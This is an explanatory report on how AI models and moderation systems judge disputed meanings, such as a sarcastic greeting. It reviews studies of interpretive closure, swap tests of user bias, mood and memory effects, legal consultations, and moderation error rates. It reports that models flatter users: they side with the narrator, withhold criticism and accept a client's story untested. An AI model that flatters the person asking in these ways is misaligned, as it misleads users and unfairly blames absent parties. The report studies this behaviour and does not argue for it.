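"Intent" here is also only loosely related to what Ana and Ben disagree about. Kwon's senders wanted a certain kind of response from the model, whereas Ben would be asking about a third person. More importantly, each message had one intended meaning, and the context made it fairly clear, so even a probe that separates these cases perfectly doesn't show that a model represents a doubtful remark as doubtful. To test that, researchers would need messages that readers interpret differently, and would have to check whether the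 probe's output for them falls between its values for the two clear cases. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) uses "intent" for whatever stays the same when a user rephrases a request, so its results don't help with disputed remarks either.

### What models tell a user who asks what someone meant

Ben will probably describe what happened and ask a model what Ana meant, rather than ask for a probability distribution. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied how models answer such questions. They wrote 24 short prompts about dating, teachers and students, workplaces and friendships, and gave each one to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash. They chose only situations that allowed several plausible interpretations and in which the user couldn't check the other person's intention. In one prompt, a supervisor has been unusually cold in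 two meetings, and the user asks whether they are overthinking it.

The researchers counted an answer as leaving the matter open only if it acknowledged unresolved uncertainty, didn't reduce the situation to one interpretation, and gave no advice that presupposed one. By their count, nine of the 72 answers (12.5%) met all three conditions. The other 63 turned an unclear situation into one settled account of what happened or what someone meant, which the researchers call interpretive closure.

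Closure took several forms, and one answer could show more than one of them. In 29 answers (40%), the model settled on a single account. Twenty of these developed the user's own suspicion, and nine replaced it with a different explanation. This split varied with whether the user told the story in the first or third person. In 63 answers, the model gave advice that assumed a particular reading. The same number used words such as "maybe" or "possibly" but were still built around one interpretation.

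Ben could easily miss this kind of hedging. A model might tell him that Ana was possibly just being friendly, but that writing the remark where everyone could see it suggests she wanted to make a point, so he should tell her it was unfair. The model would be admitting doubt and then giving advice that assumes the unfriendly reading. If Ana meant a greeting, following that advice would start a quarrel. The model could instead suggest that he ask her what she meant, which would make sense on either reading.

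The published counts are inconsistent, however. Gemini gave presumptuous advice in all 24 of its answers and GPT-4o in 23, so at most one answer from those two models could have met the criterion. Claude hedged misleadingly in 22 of its 24, so at most two of its answers could have met it. At most three answers could therefore have left the matter open, rather than nine. Nine answers contained no presumptuous advice and nine contained no misleading hedging, but these can't be the same nine. The corrected figure would make the models look worse, but the mistake is a reason not to rely on the exact percentage.

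The coding is another reason for caution. The first author based the prompts on personal experiences and also coded all the answers, using a codebook the team had discussed. Nobody else coded them independently, so Yuan and colleagues could not report how often two coders would agree. This matters most for the judgments about advice and hedging, which leave the coder a lot of discretion. For example, Gemini suggested "a direct, but gentle, conversation" to a user whose friend hadn't repaid some money. The study counts this suggestion as closure because it treats the matter as an awkwardness the friends can repair. Another coder might have said that a gentle conversation is sensible whether the friend forgot the debt or was avoiding it.

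The criterion is strict enough that a useful answer could easily fail it. The share of answers that settled on a single account, 40%, is probably a better measure of how often the models took a side. But the system prompt had told the models that the situation was ambiguous, which should have made it easier to leave the question open. It also asked them to help the user interpret the situation and to reply conversationally. Each exchange ended after one answer, so a model that needed more information had no chance to get it.

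Yuan and colleagues queried the models in March 2025. By September 2026, when Ibrahim and Zaki ran their tests, all three companies had much newer models, so neither 12.5% nor 40% should be used as an estimate for the assistants people use now.

The study also can't show that the models' interpretations were wrong, because nobody asked the supervisor or the friend what they had meant. An ambiguous situation can still favour one explanation. If seven in ten remarks like Ana's are greetings, a model is accurate when it tells Ben that hers was probably a greeting, even though an answer built around that reading could count as closure.

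## Does the verdict change with who tells the story and who spoke?

Suppose Ben asks an AI system what Ana meant by "Nice of you to join us", and Ana later asks the same system about the same message. If the system has both accounts each time, it should give Ben and Ana the same estimate, because what Ana meant doesn't depend on who is asking.

A swap test checks whether the verdict depends on who tells the story. It gives a system the same dispute twice, with the user on a different side each time, and compares the verdicts. If the system puts the chance that a remark was a reproach at 65% when Ben is the user and 35% when Ana is, the 30-point difference comes from which of them is the user. A system that calls every remark a reproach would also pass, so passing doesn't show that a system is accurate.

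### Sixty disputes with the user on each side

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) ran a swap test on 60 disputes over matters such as dirty dishes, overhanging trees and inheritances. Every prompt contained both sides' full accounts, based on the same facts. For each dispute, they changed only the order of the accounts and which one was labelled "my side" or "their side", making 240 prompts in total. The model had to side with either "You" or "Them".

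For a dispute between parties A and B, they measured how far the labels moved the model's log odds of siding with A:

$$\text{gap}=\ln\text{odds}(A \mid \text{user is }A)-\ln\text{odds}(A \mid \text{user is }B)$$

A model that ignores the labels has a gap of zero. The average gap was 16.10 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 would be undecided without the label, and the label shifts it equally in either direction, a gap of 9.34 means odds of about 107 to 1 in the user's favour, or a 99% chance of siding with the user. In a minority of disputes, however, GPT-4.1 leaned against the user.

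Christian and Mazor then tried to remove the bias:

| Remedy | Gap for Qwen2.5-7B | Gap for GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.10 | 9.34 |
| Telling the model to ignore which party is the user, or to answer as if it didn't know | More than 11 | 2.5 to 6.6 |
| Telling the model not to be sycophantic (biased towards the user) | More than 11 | −5.94 |
| Showing the model a blinded copy's answer | Much smaller, but above zero | Much smaller, but above zero |

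Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it biased against the user. Under the same assumptions as before, a gap of −5.94 means the user has about a 5% chance of winning an evenly balanced dispute.

The most effective remedy was self-blinding, in which a fresh copy of the model judges the dispute with the labels replaced by random letters, such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". The original model receives the copy's answer and then gives its own. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the copy favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models sometimes favour the user knowingly. The seven-point gap shows that the label still affected the final answer, but not why.

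A developer can avoid the remaining bias by using the blinded copy's answer directly. Relying on the model to arrange this itself would be unwise, because when the models could choose whether to consult a copy, Qwen almost never did, and both models often left out information the copy needed.

The test made models choose between two sides, so they couldn't answer that the evidence was balanced. They also had to judge who was right, which is a different question from what someone meant. Blinding can't supply a missing account, either. If only Ben writes to the system, it still has only his version after the word "me" is removed.

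### Changing how the story is told

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) kept the narrator's side of the story but changed how it was told. They took 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A model rewrote each post in 11 ways meant to preserve the conflict, and four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made 129,156 judgments about who was at fault.

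Surface edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. This is no more than the models' ordinary inconsistency, since about 8% of verdicts changed when the models judged the same text again. Changes in point of view altered 24.3%. For 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after surface edits but changed with the point of view.

The narrator's perspective may explain only a small part of this. One of the two point-of-view rewrites kept the story in the first person and mainly replaced the forum's jargon with a plain "Am I at fault?". It still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, while the third-person rewrite flipped 27.3%. Moving the instructions elsewhere in the prompt flipped 22.5% of verdicts on a sample of unaltered posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also acknowledge that changing the point of view can make someone's intentions more or less prominent. The models therefore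 seem sensitive to presentation in general.

Models changed their verdicts mostly on ambiguous posts. A rewrite had an estimated 15% to 25% chance of flipping the verdict on posts that a model judged the same way nearly every time, and a 35% to 55% chance on posts where its verdicts varied more. A user can therefore get a rough warning that a verdict is unstable by asking the same question several times in fresh conversations. Verdicts that blamed nobody or everybody flipped most, while verdicts that blamed only the other person were the most stable. The published flip rates for these categories are too high to fit the overall average, so the ranking is more reliable than the numbers.

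Some rewrites added a sentence meant to influence the verdict. When the narrator's account included a line like "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator rose by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him when a line defending himself was added. Like Ana's denial, such a line is weak evidence either way.

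Yuan and colleagues also found signs of a narrator effect in their study of ambiguous situations. Models developed the narrator's suspicion into a full account in 36% of answers to first-person stories and 19% of answers to third-person ones. With only 36 answers in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

### Feelings and memories

A system may also know how Ben has been feeling. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 200 posts from the same forum. They first asked each model to comment on the narrator's actions, then sent it the post as though the user had written it. When replying to the user, the models left out between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of their critical judgments, and they rarely became more critical.

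These figures probably overstate how much the models side with users, because only the first version asked for an evaluation. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, the narrator was the user both times, but removing the request for a verdict cut the share of answers blaming the narrator alone from 38% to 9%.

The effect of emotion is easier to interpret, because Li and colleagues measured it by comparing answers to the same user message with and without a note about the user's mood. A note that the user had been lonely increased the share of withheld criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points. Distress increased it by 10.3 points and joy by 7.8, so sympathy for unhappy users can't be the whole explanation.

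On a second set of posts, which expressed unpopular opinions, the models often responded to emotion by taking no position. If the user had been angry, GPT-4o did this 63 percentage points more often in cases where it had originally disagreed. Ben's mood has little bearing on what Ana meant, so it shouldn't turn a clear answer into a vague one, even though the vague answer can look suitably cautious.

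Memory can have a similar effect. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students, who averaged 90 queries each. They gave five models ten everyday conflicts in which the Reddit forum had blamed the person asking. They counted, with and without a student's chat history, how often a model failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

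| Model | No history | Change with full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

A memory profile, which is a summary of the user based on past conversations, had a much larger effect than the conversations themselves, perhaps because it came with an instruction to personalise the answer.

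Conversation history can be useful evidence, for example if it contains Ana's messages to other latecomers. But the ten conflicts didn't come from the students' lives, so the students' conversations contained no evidence about them. Even machine-generated conversations unrelated to any user raised the figure by 9 points for Gemini and by 15 for Llama 4 Scout, the fifth model.

### When a model hears only one side

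An adviser that hears only Ben's account needs to ask what he left out, and an agreeable model may ask less often. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed real conflicts with a model. The sycophantic version mentioned the other person less often than the non-sycophantic one and was much less likely to prompt the user to consider that person's perspective.

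*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models examine a client's story in a legal consultation. Legal experts wrote two accounts of each of 461 Chinese and American court cases, one of what the client believed and one of what the court found. A model playing the lawyer could question a simulated client for up to ten turns before writing a legal memo. The client answered from the client's account, and graders scored the memo against both accounts.

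GPT-5.5, the best of 26 models, scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. It collected 84% of the relevant facts but scored only 0.583 for handling them correctly in the memo. Zhang and colleagues treat a large gap between the scores for collecting and handling facts as a sign that a model has accepted the client's story without testing it.

In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95% of the facts but scored 0.10 for handling them. It accepted the client's theory that his employer had underpaid him and did not first check whether any contract or policy entitled him to the bonus. In another case, the client gave evasive answers about a photograph and an online report, and Kimi-K2.6 filled the gaps with a stronger story in which the report was fabricated and the photograph was identifiable.

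A low score can also mean that the model missed a point of law. *DLawBench* doesn't include a swap test, in which the opposing party would consult the same model about the same case. The models did worse with clients who were deferential or reluctant to talk than with cooperative ones. Clients who challenged the models caused much less trouble. This suggests that missing information was a bigger problem than pressure from the client.

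### The same joke from a different speaker

The verdict can also depend on who made the remark. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, gave five models a joke that one person had told another, then swapped the speaker and the listener. The models had to judge whether the speaker's intent was benign, malicious or uncertain. The first two rows below come from jokes that mentioned no social group.

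| Speaker and listener | Judged malicious | Judged malicious after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Able-bodied person to disabled person | 46.2% | 21.4% |
| Wealthy person to poor person | 51.5% | 31.2% |
| White person to Black person, joking about Chinese people | 73.1% | 44.3% |

The models also inferred different motives depending on who was speaking to whom. They classed a joke as self-defeating 27.5% of the time when a poor person told it to a wealthy one, and 14.4% of the time when a wealthy person told it to a poor one. They rarely chose "uncertain", even though they had almost no information about the speakers beyond their group.

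Kim and colleagues accept that the same words can carry different implications depending on who says them to whom, and they don't argue that a model should treat every pairing alike. They object that the models judged confidently from identity alone, when they should have expressed uncertainty or asked for more context.

### Evidence or bias?

Who the speaker or narrator is can be legitimate evidence of what the speaker meant. If Ana is Ben's manager, she is responsible for punctuality, so she is more likely to have meant a reproach than if she were an intern. But by Bayes' rule, such a fact should change an estimate only to the extent that it is more likely under one reading than the other, given everything else the system knows.

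This makes GPT-4.1's preference for the user hard to defend. People may be somewhat more willing to ask for a verdict when they are right. But to justify a gap of 9.34, they would have to be about 107 times as likely to ask when right as when wrong, even given what the model has read in both accounts.

Experiments on factual questions also suggest that models don't treat a user's opinion simply as evidence. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. The models agreed with the user 64% of the time on average. As evidence, a professor's opinion should count for more than a beginner's, but the user's stated expertise changed the rate by less than five points. The models also agreed more often when the wrong answer was introduced with "I believe" than with "they believe".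 These models are old and weak, so newer ones may behave differently.

The humour results are harder to judge. The odds that the models would call a joke malicious were about three times as high when an able-bodied person told it to a disabled person as when the roles were reversed. That would be accurate if the actual odds of malice differed by the same factor, but nobody knows whether they do, because the jokes had no author labels. The study therefore shows that the models treat the speakers differently, but not how large a difference, if any, would be justified.

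Even an accurate difference between groups may be a poor reason to blame an individual, as in Peet's rodeo example.

To tell evidence from bias, a test has to change one thing at a time:

| What the test changes | What it must hold fixed | What difference is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Which party is the user | Both full accounts and the question, with results averaged over both orders | Almost none |
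| First or third person | The facts, the vocabulary, the question and which party is the user | None |
| The user's mood or unrelated history | Everything known about the dispute | Almost none |
| The speaker's identity | The words, the listener, their relationship and what happened before | The difference that author labels show |

A test of whether identity affects the verdict should change the speaker's identity and the listener's separately. Kim and colleagues swapped both at once, so their results can't show whether the models were suspicious of able-bodied speakers or protective of disabled listeners.

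Testers can also supply the information that a model may be using identity to guess. A model that suspects Ana because she is a manager should largely stop once it learns that she greets everyone with the same phrase, including people who are early. If it still gives very different estimates for managers and interns, it is probably relying on a stereotype. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026) swapped the roles of a professor and a student in a violent dispute. When Claude and Qwen offered protective advice to only one party, they chose the person with a medical report, whichever role that person had, even though the other person had the more serious injury.

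Each comparison also needs repeated runs of the unchanged prompt, or ordinary inconsistency may look like bias. It should focus on the verdicts themselves rather than their tone. Some of the measures in *Harsher on Male?* (2026), which tests for gender bias in conflicts, count punitive, sympathetic and hedging words about the person who broke a rule, but a model could use gentler words for one gender while blaming both equally.

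Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, showed how easily tone and verdict can be confused. They had a model rewrite forum comments that blamed the person asking, so that the comments engaged more with that person's perspective. The rewrites kept the verdict 98% of the time but scored much higher on common measures of sycophancy, and readers rated them 1.5 points better on a seven-point scale. A system can therefore tell Ben that it understands why the message stung and still give him the same estimate it would give Ana. Isley and colleagues found that models did this better when first anchored to their own independent judgment.

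## How often do content moderation systems misjudge what a post meant?

Nobody publishes how often content moderation systems misjudge what a post meant. Platforms, regulators and appeal bodies instead count the decisions that someone later judged wrong for any reason, and their figures range from under 10% to 70%.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) covers the EU, where the act gives users the right to challenge platforms' actions against their posts and accounts. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* covers disputes that users took to an independent body. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates precision, the share of removals on Facebook and Instagram that were correct.

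| Source | Decisions counted | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 165 million decisions that users appealed to the platforms | 30% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | 2,907 disputed decisions of all kinds | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | 77 removals for hate speech | 45% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | 1,433 refusals to remove reported hate speech | 70% |
| Meta | All Facebook removals, mid-2026, estimated from a sample | About 9% |
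| Meta | All Instagram removals, mid-2026, estimated from a sample | About 8% |

The 2,907 decisions cover only disputes in which Appeals Centre Europe saw the content. In another 7,378 disputes, mostly about suspended accounts, the platform didn't supply it, so the centre found for the user by default. Including these default decisions would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%, but the increase wouldn't reflect how well platforms judge posts. The figure for hate speech removals is imprecise because it is based on 77 cases. The true rate for such disputes could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 57%.

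Meta's error rates are low, but they apply to a very large number of posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) published the company's first global figures for precision (the share of removals that were correct), which were above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Mistakes that quarter came to about 36.5 million posts on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, according to Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. In the next quarter, a bug more than doubled the number of posts removed by mistake for "a very brief period", according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

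### How high precision and a high overturn rate can both be true

Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 91% of the removals are correct. One in five people appeal when the platform removes their post by mistake, and one in fifty appeal when the removal is correct. The reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

| | Removals | Appeals | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 910,000 | 18,200 | 0 |
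| Mistaken | 90,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 36,200 | 18,000 |

The platform loses half its appeals even though only 9% of its removals were wrong. More generally, if precision is *p* and people with a good case are *k* times as likely to appeal as people without one, the overturn rate is

$$\frac{k(1-p)}{k(1-p)+p}$$

With precision at 91%, a *k* of about 4 gives the Commission's 30%, and a *k* of about 15 gives the Appeals Centre's 59%. (The real figures also cover other platforms and other kinds of decision, so this shows only that the numbers are compatible.)

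Most people whose posts are wrongly removed probably never appeal. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025, and 786,034 posts restored after a complaint. If one removal in ten was wrong, as Meta's first global figure suggests, Meta made about 2.4 million mistakes and corrected at most a third of them after complaints.

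Precision also ignores posts that a platform should have removed but didn't. A system that removed only the most blatant abuse would have nearly perfect precision but miss every veiled insult. The 70% in the table concerns these misses, but it isn't a general miss rate either, because the people who bring the disputes choose the posts. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed roughly 2,100 posts that platforms had left up, and three organisations that work against hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of them. The centre disagreed with the platform in 84% of the cases from one of these organisations, the Slovak group digiQ.

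An overturned decision isn't necessarily wrong, either. The Appeals Centre assesses whether a decision followed the platform's own policies, with reference to human rights, and its findings aren't binding. It knows of only a handful of those 1,000 disputes in which the platform followed its recommendation. In the others, the platform refused or didn't reply, so the platform and the Centre may just disagree.

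### How Meta decides that a removal was right

To estimate precision, Meta's reviewers label each post in a sample of removed posts as violating Meta's rules or not. Two people may label the same post, with a third to break ties (Meta, *Precision*, 2025).

Suppose a platform has removed "Nice of you to join us" as harassment, and 60% of its trained reviewers would agree with that. A panel of this kind would uphold the removal 65% of the time, and the post would then be counted as a correct removal, with no record of the disagreement. Meta reports a margin of error, but it covers only the chance that the sample was unrepresentative, not doubt about any particular post.

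Meta's published method doesn't include asking authors what they meant. If an automated system classifies a joke as a threat and the reviewers make the same mistake, the removal counts as correct and precision goes up. Precision therefore estimates how often Meta's reviewers agree with its enforcement, which is reasonable for a company to monitor, but it can't reveal misreadings that the two share.

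A single average also hides errors on the kinds of post where meaning matters most. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam posts a quarter but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Suppose it removes 300 million spam posts with 92% precision and 10 million supposed threats with 60% precision. Overall precision would still be 91%. Meta therefore measures precision separately for each type of violation when it estimates the number of mistakes, but its headline figures are averages across all types.

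### How many of the mistakes are about meaning?

Many wrong removals have causes other than misreading a post, such as the bug in late 2025. *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), a paper by the Oversight Board, the independent panel that reviews some of Meta's decisions, describes another example. A supporter of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny called another user a "cowardly bot", and Meta removed the comment as bullying. Meta had understood the comment correctly, since the user evidently meant to insult someone, but the Board overturned the removal because it thought the rule was too blunt for a political argument.

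Facebook's EU figures include the reason for each removal, so they allow a rough estimate. The percentages below are approximate because some restored posts relate to complaints from an earlier period.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Complaints | Restored | Restored as share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 120,055 | 19,443 | 16% |
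| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 312,166 | 54,020 | 17% |
| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 511,211 | 86,075 | 35,083 | 41% |
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 389,031 | 105,829 | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 396,344 | 218,366 | 55% |
| All reasons | 23,800,120 | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 35% |

The first four rows cover the categories where moderators most often have to judge what someone meant, such as whether a post praises a terrorist group or condemns it. These categories account for about 17% of restored posts, close to their 15% share of removals, so misread intent probably causes a minority of the mistakes that Facebook corrects. This is a rough estimate, because some errors in these categories have other causes and a few errors in other categories come from misreading intent.

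The low rates for hateful conduct, bullying and threats could mean that Facebook judges such posts well, or that the second review repeats the first one's misreading. A nudity mistake is often visible to anyone who looks again. In one of the Board's early cases, an automated system removed a picture about breast cancer symptoms although the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese. Rereading a disputed remark, however, may add nothing. Users file 21 complaints per 100 removals for hateful conduct, compared with about four per 100 for spam, so many of them evidently disagree with the decision. Meta cautions that some restored posts had not been removed in error and that some wrongly removed posts are never restored.

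In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against hate speech removals. A new feature let users explain the purpose of their post, and about eight in ten used it. According to the Oversight Board, one in three of those users chose "it was a joke" and one in five said they had wanted to raise awareness. That is roughly 1.9 million appeals claiming the post was a joke and 1.1 million claiming it was meant to raise awareness.

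These can't all be mistakes. Choosing "it was a joke" is weak evidence of what the author meant, like Ana's denial, and even a sincere joke can break the rules if it demeans people. But the figures show that disputes about purpose are routine in hate speech appeals, and that moderators will usually have to settle them without knowing the author.

### Four remarks removed as threats

Meta's *Rhetorical Threats Against Authorities* (2026) describes four posts and comments from July and August 2025. Meta removed all of them under its violence and incitement policy, then decided on further review that it had been wrong and restored them.

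- A user writing in Amharic expressed hope for peace between Ethiopia and Eritrea, and added that "this Nazi Isaias", meaning Eritrea's leader, "should be eliminated".
- A user writing in Urdu about poverty in a province of Pakistan asked Allah to damn the corrupt officers who sell people's rights for money.
- A user writing in Ukrainian told politicians that they would be "judged and beaten harshly" for their actions.
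- A user writing in Italian commented on photos of performers playing football with a replica of the Spanish dictator Franco's head, and wanted them to do it again with Mussolini's.

The Italian comment is the most clearly not a literal threat, because Mussolini has been dead since 1945. But the user also wrote of sending Mussolini's present-day admirers to the place where his corpse was displayed, which is harder to dismiss. The Ukrainian post makes more sense as a prediction of disgrace than as a plan to hit anyone.

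The error with the Urdu post came earlier, in translating its literal meaning. Meta first translated it as asking Allah to "drown those bastards", which is more violent than the original and contains an insult that the corrected translation doesn't. Anyone who relied on that version was judging words the user hadn't written, and more skill in reading intent wouldn't have fixed the error.

Automated moderation may make more mistakes in some languages than in others. Meta later reversed 10.7% of the automated actions it took against English-language Facebook posts in the EU in the first half of 2025, compared with 20.6% for Spanish posts and 23.1% for Italian ones. People who write in different languages may also differ in how readily they complain, so the gap doesn't directly measure a difference in accuracy.

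The Amharic comment is the hardest of the four. "Eliminated" can mean removed from office or killed, and Meta reversed its decision without explaining why it settled on the milder reading. Nobody appears to have asked the user, so what he or she meant is still unknown.

Oversight Board cases show what sort of remark Meta misjudges. In *Elon Musk Satire* (2024), Meta had removed an Instagram post containing an invented thread in which Musk reacts to an offensive post. The offensive words were part of the satire. Meta also removed, as hateful conduct, a series of images honouring the love stories of older lesbians, and restored it after the Board took up the case, as the American magazine The Advocate reported. Cases like these can't provide an error rate, because the Board chooses them from the appeals it receives and issues summary decisions of this kind only when Meta has already admitted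 a mistake.

One misjudgment can also cause many wrongful removals. A reviewer at Meta wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of banned images, and automated systems then removed it wherever it appeared. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Oversight Board. Meta would count these removals as hundreds of mistakes, although only one person had misread the cartoon.

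### A hostile post that looked harmless

The opposite error is to miss hostility that a writer has disguised. In another case from the Oversight Board's paper, Meta left up a Facebook post with a picture of a striped curtain in blue, pink and white, and Polish text about "curtains that hang themselves" and "spring cleaning".

Each part of the post is innocent on its own, since curtains do hang and people wash them in spring. But the curtains are in the colours of the transgender flag, and a reader who notices this will take "hang" as a reference to suicide and the cleaning as approval of it. The user also admitted in their profile to being transphobic, which makes an accidental resemblance very unlikely. The reader infers the hostile message through the kind of reasoning Grice described, because it explains every detail while the literal message has little point.

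The Board overturned the decision. It faulted the failure to put the clues together and found nothing wrong with Meta's policy. Unlike most disputes about intent, this one could be settled without private knowledge. All the relevant evidence was on Facebook, but some was in the picture and some in the profile, so a system that scored the text alone would have processed only a remark about curtains.

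Human reviewers miss such posts too. The Oversight Board's *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech* covers two posts that used monkey emojis to dehumanise people. Sixty-two users reported one of them. Meta's automated systems left both up, and so did its human reviewers after users appealed. The company removed the posts in July 2025, only after the Board had selected the cases.

### Language models and quoted, reclaimed or joking speech

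Researchers can test for misreading by choosing posts whose wording conflicts with their apparent purpose. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries. The services often relied on words that name a group, such as "black", so they flagged counter-speech, which answers or condemns hatred, and slurs reclaimed by the insulted group. They also missed insults that named no group. Users who repeat hateful words to condemn or mock them bring similar complaints of misreading to the Oversight Board.

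Newer tools that apply a written policy have similar trouble. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, gave eight AI systems 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, against Black people, gay men or women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement. They did worst on the slur against Black people, where nearly every score was below zero.

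About 59% of the uses were reclaimed, so a system that labeled every use as reclaimed would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better, and only when the prompt included definitions of the two kinds of use. WildGuard, a moderation model from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, but that result is partly unfair because its makers designed it to screen requests to chatbots. The result for Meta's LlamaGuard 3 is stronger evidence, because it often flagged reclaimed slurs as hate even though its policy forbids content that "demeans or dehumanizes people", which reclaimed slurs generally don't do.

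Giving the systems information about reclaimed language improved some but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. Chance and Chang added a line to the policy of ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, saying that reclaimed language was allowed. The model's estimated probability of a violation then fell by 13 percentage points for reclaimed uses and 6 for derogatory ones. They describe this as a uniform drop that didn't help the model tell the two apart. But the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed uses, so the line seems to have helped a little while also letting more real abuse through.

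Part of the disagreement may come from the test. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the community in question, while the basic prompt gave the models only a definition of the task. The labels are also readers' judgments, which no author confirmed. A model that can't tell who wrote a slur has good reason to be unsure, but a score based on yes-or-no answers doesn't show whether the model was unsure.

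Sarcasm leads moderation systems to flag harmless posts and miss hateful ones. For *SarcasTraps*, Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026) collected 479 entries from a Turkish discussion site and had three people label each for sarcasm and hate speech. Under the title "Do the Freemasons or the Jews rule the world?", one user answered that minibus and taxi drivers do. The annotators labeled this sarcastic but not hateful. Another user wrote that Syrian refugees were tired from the war and deserved to enjoy the beach a little, which the annotators took as mockery of the refugees.

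Older classifiers trained on Turkish hate speech missed more of the hateful entries when they were sarcastic. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 caught more of them, but their precision (the share of flagged entries that were hateful) fell substantially. Some of that fall was inevitable, because 47% of the sarcastic entries were hateful, compared with 55% of the others. For this reason alone, the precision of a model that caught 90% of hateful entries and wrongly flagged 20% of non-hateful ones would fall from 85% to 80%.

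A platform could try to reduce such errors by telling the model who is speaking, but that can introduce the identity bias that Kim and colleagues found with jokes. (Their prompt allowed only a two-word answer, so the models couldn't ask how well the two people knew each other.)

The language models in these tests are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, and platforms are replacing their own systems. Meta's evidence for its newer AI comes mostly from tasks where intent is seldom in dispute. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that the systems caught more than twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and cut user reports of celebrity impersonation by 80%. A similar comparison on satire, quotation and reclaimed words, using posts labelled by the people who wrote them, would be needed to show whether the systems also misread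 fewer people.

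## What do AI summaries and AI mediators do with a disputed meaning?

A summariser doesn't have to give a verdict as a moderator does, but its choice of verb can amount to one. Suppose an AI assistant writes up the call that Ben joined late:

| Sentence in the summary | What it tells someone who wasn't there |
|---|---|
| Ana mocked Ben for being late. | Ana meant to ridicule him. |
| Ana greeted Ben. | Ana meant to be friendly. |
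| Ana wrote "Nice of you to join us", which Ben took as a reproach. | What Ana wrote and how Ben understood it |
| Ana claimed that her message to Ben was a greeting. | Ana gave an explanation that may not be true. |

Only the third sentence records the dispute without hinting at who is right. But it is accurate only if Ben said how he took the message, and it is one-sided unless the summary adds that Ana said she was greeting him.

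### Describing the tone of an argument

A summary that leaves out tone may not explain why people fell out. In *How Did We Get Here?*, Hua, Chernogor and colleagues (2024) had people summarise how 50 arguments on a Reddit forum developed, and compared these summaries with GPT-3.5's. In an argument about capitalism, the human summariser wrote that Speaker 4 "rudely invalidates" Speaker 2's response, presenting the rudeness as a fact about Speaker 4. GPT-3.5 described Speaker 2 as "perceiving Speaker4's questions as confrontational", which makes the confrontation Speaker 2's impression. The human summary also says that Speaker 4 later clarified their intentions, but doesn't explain what they were.

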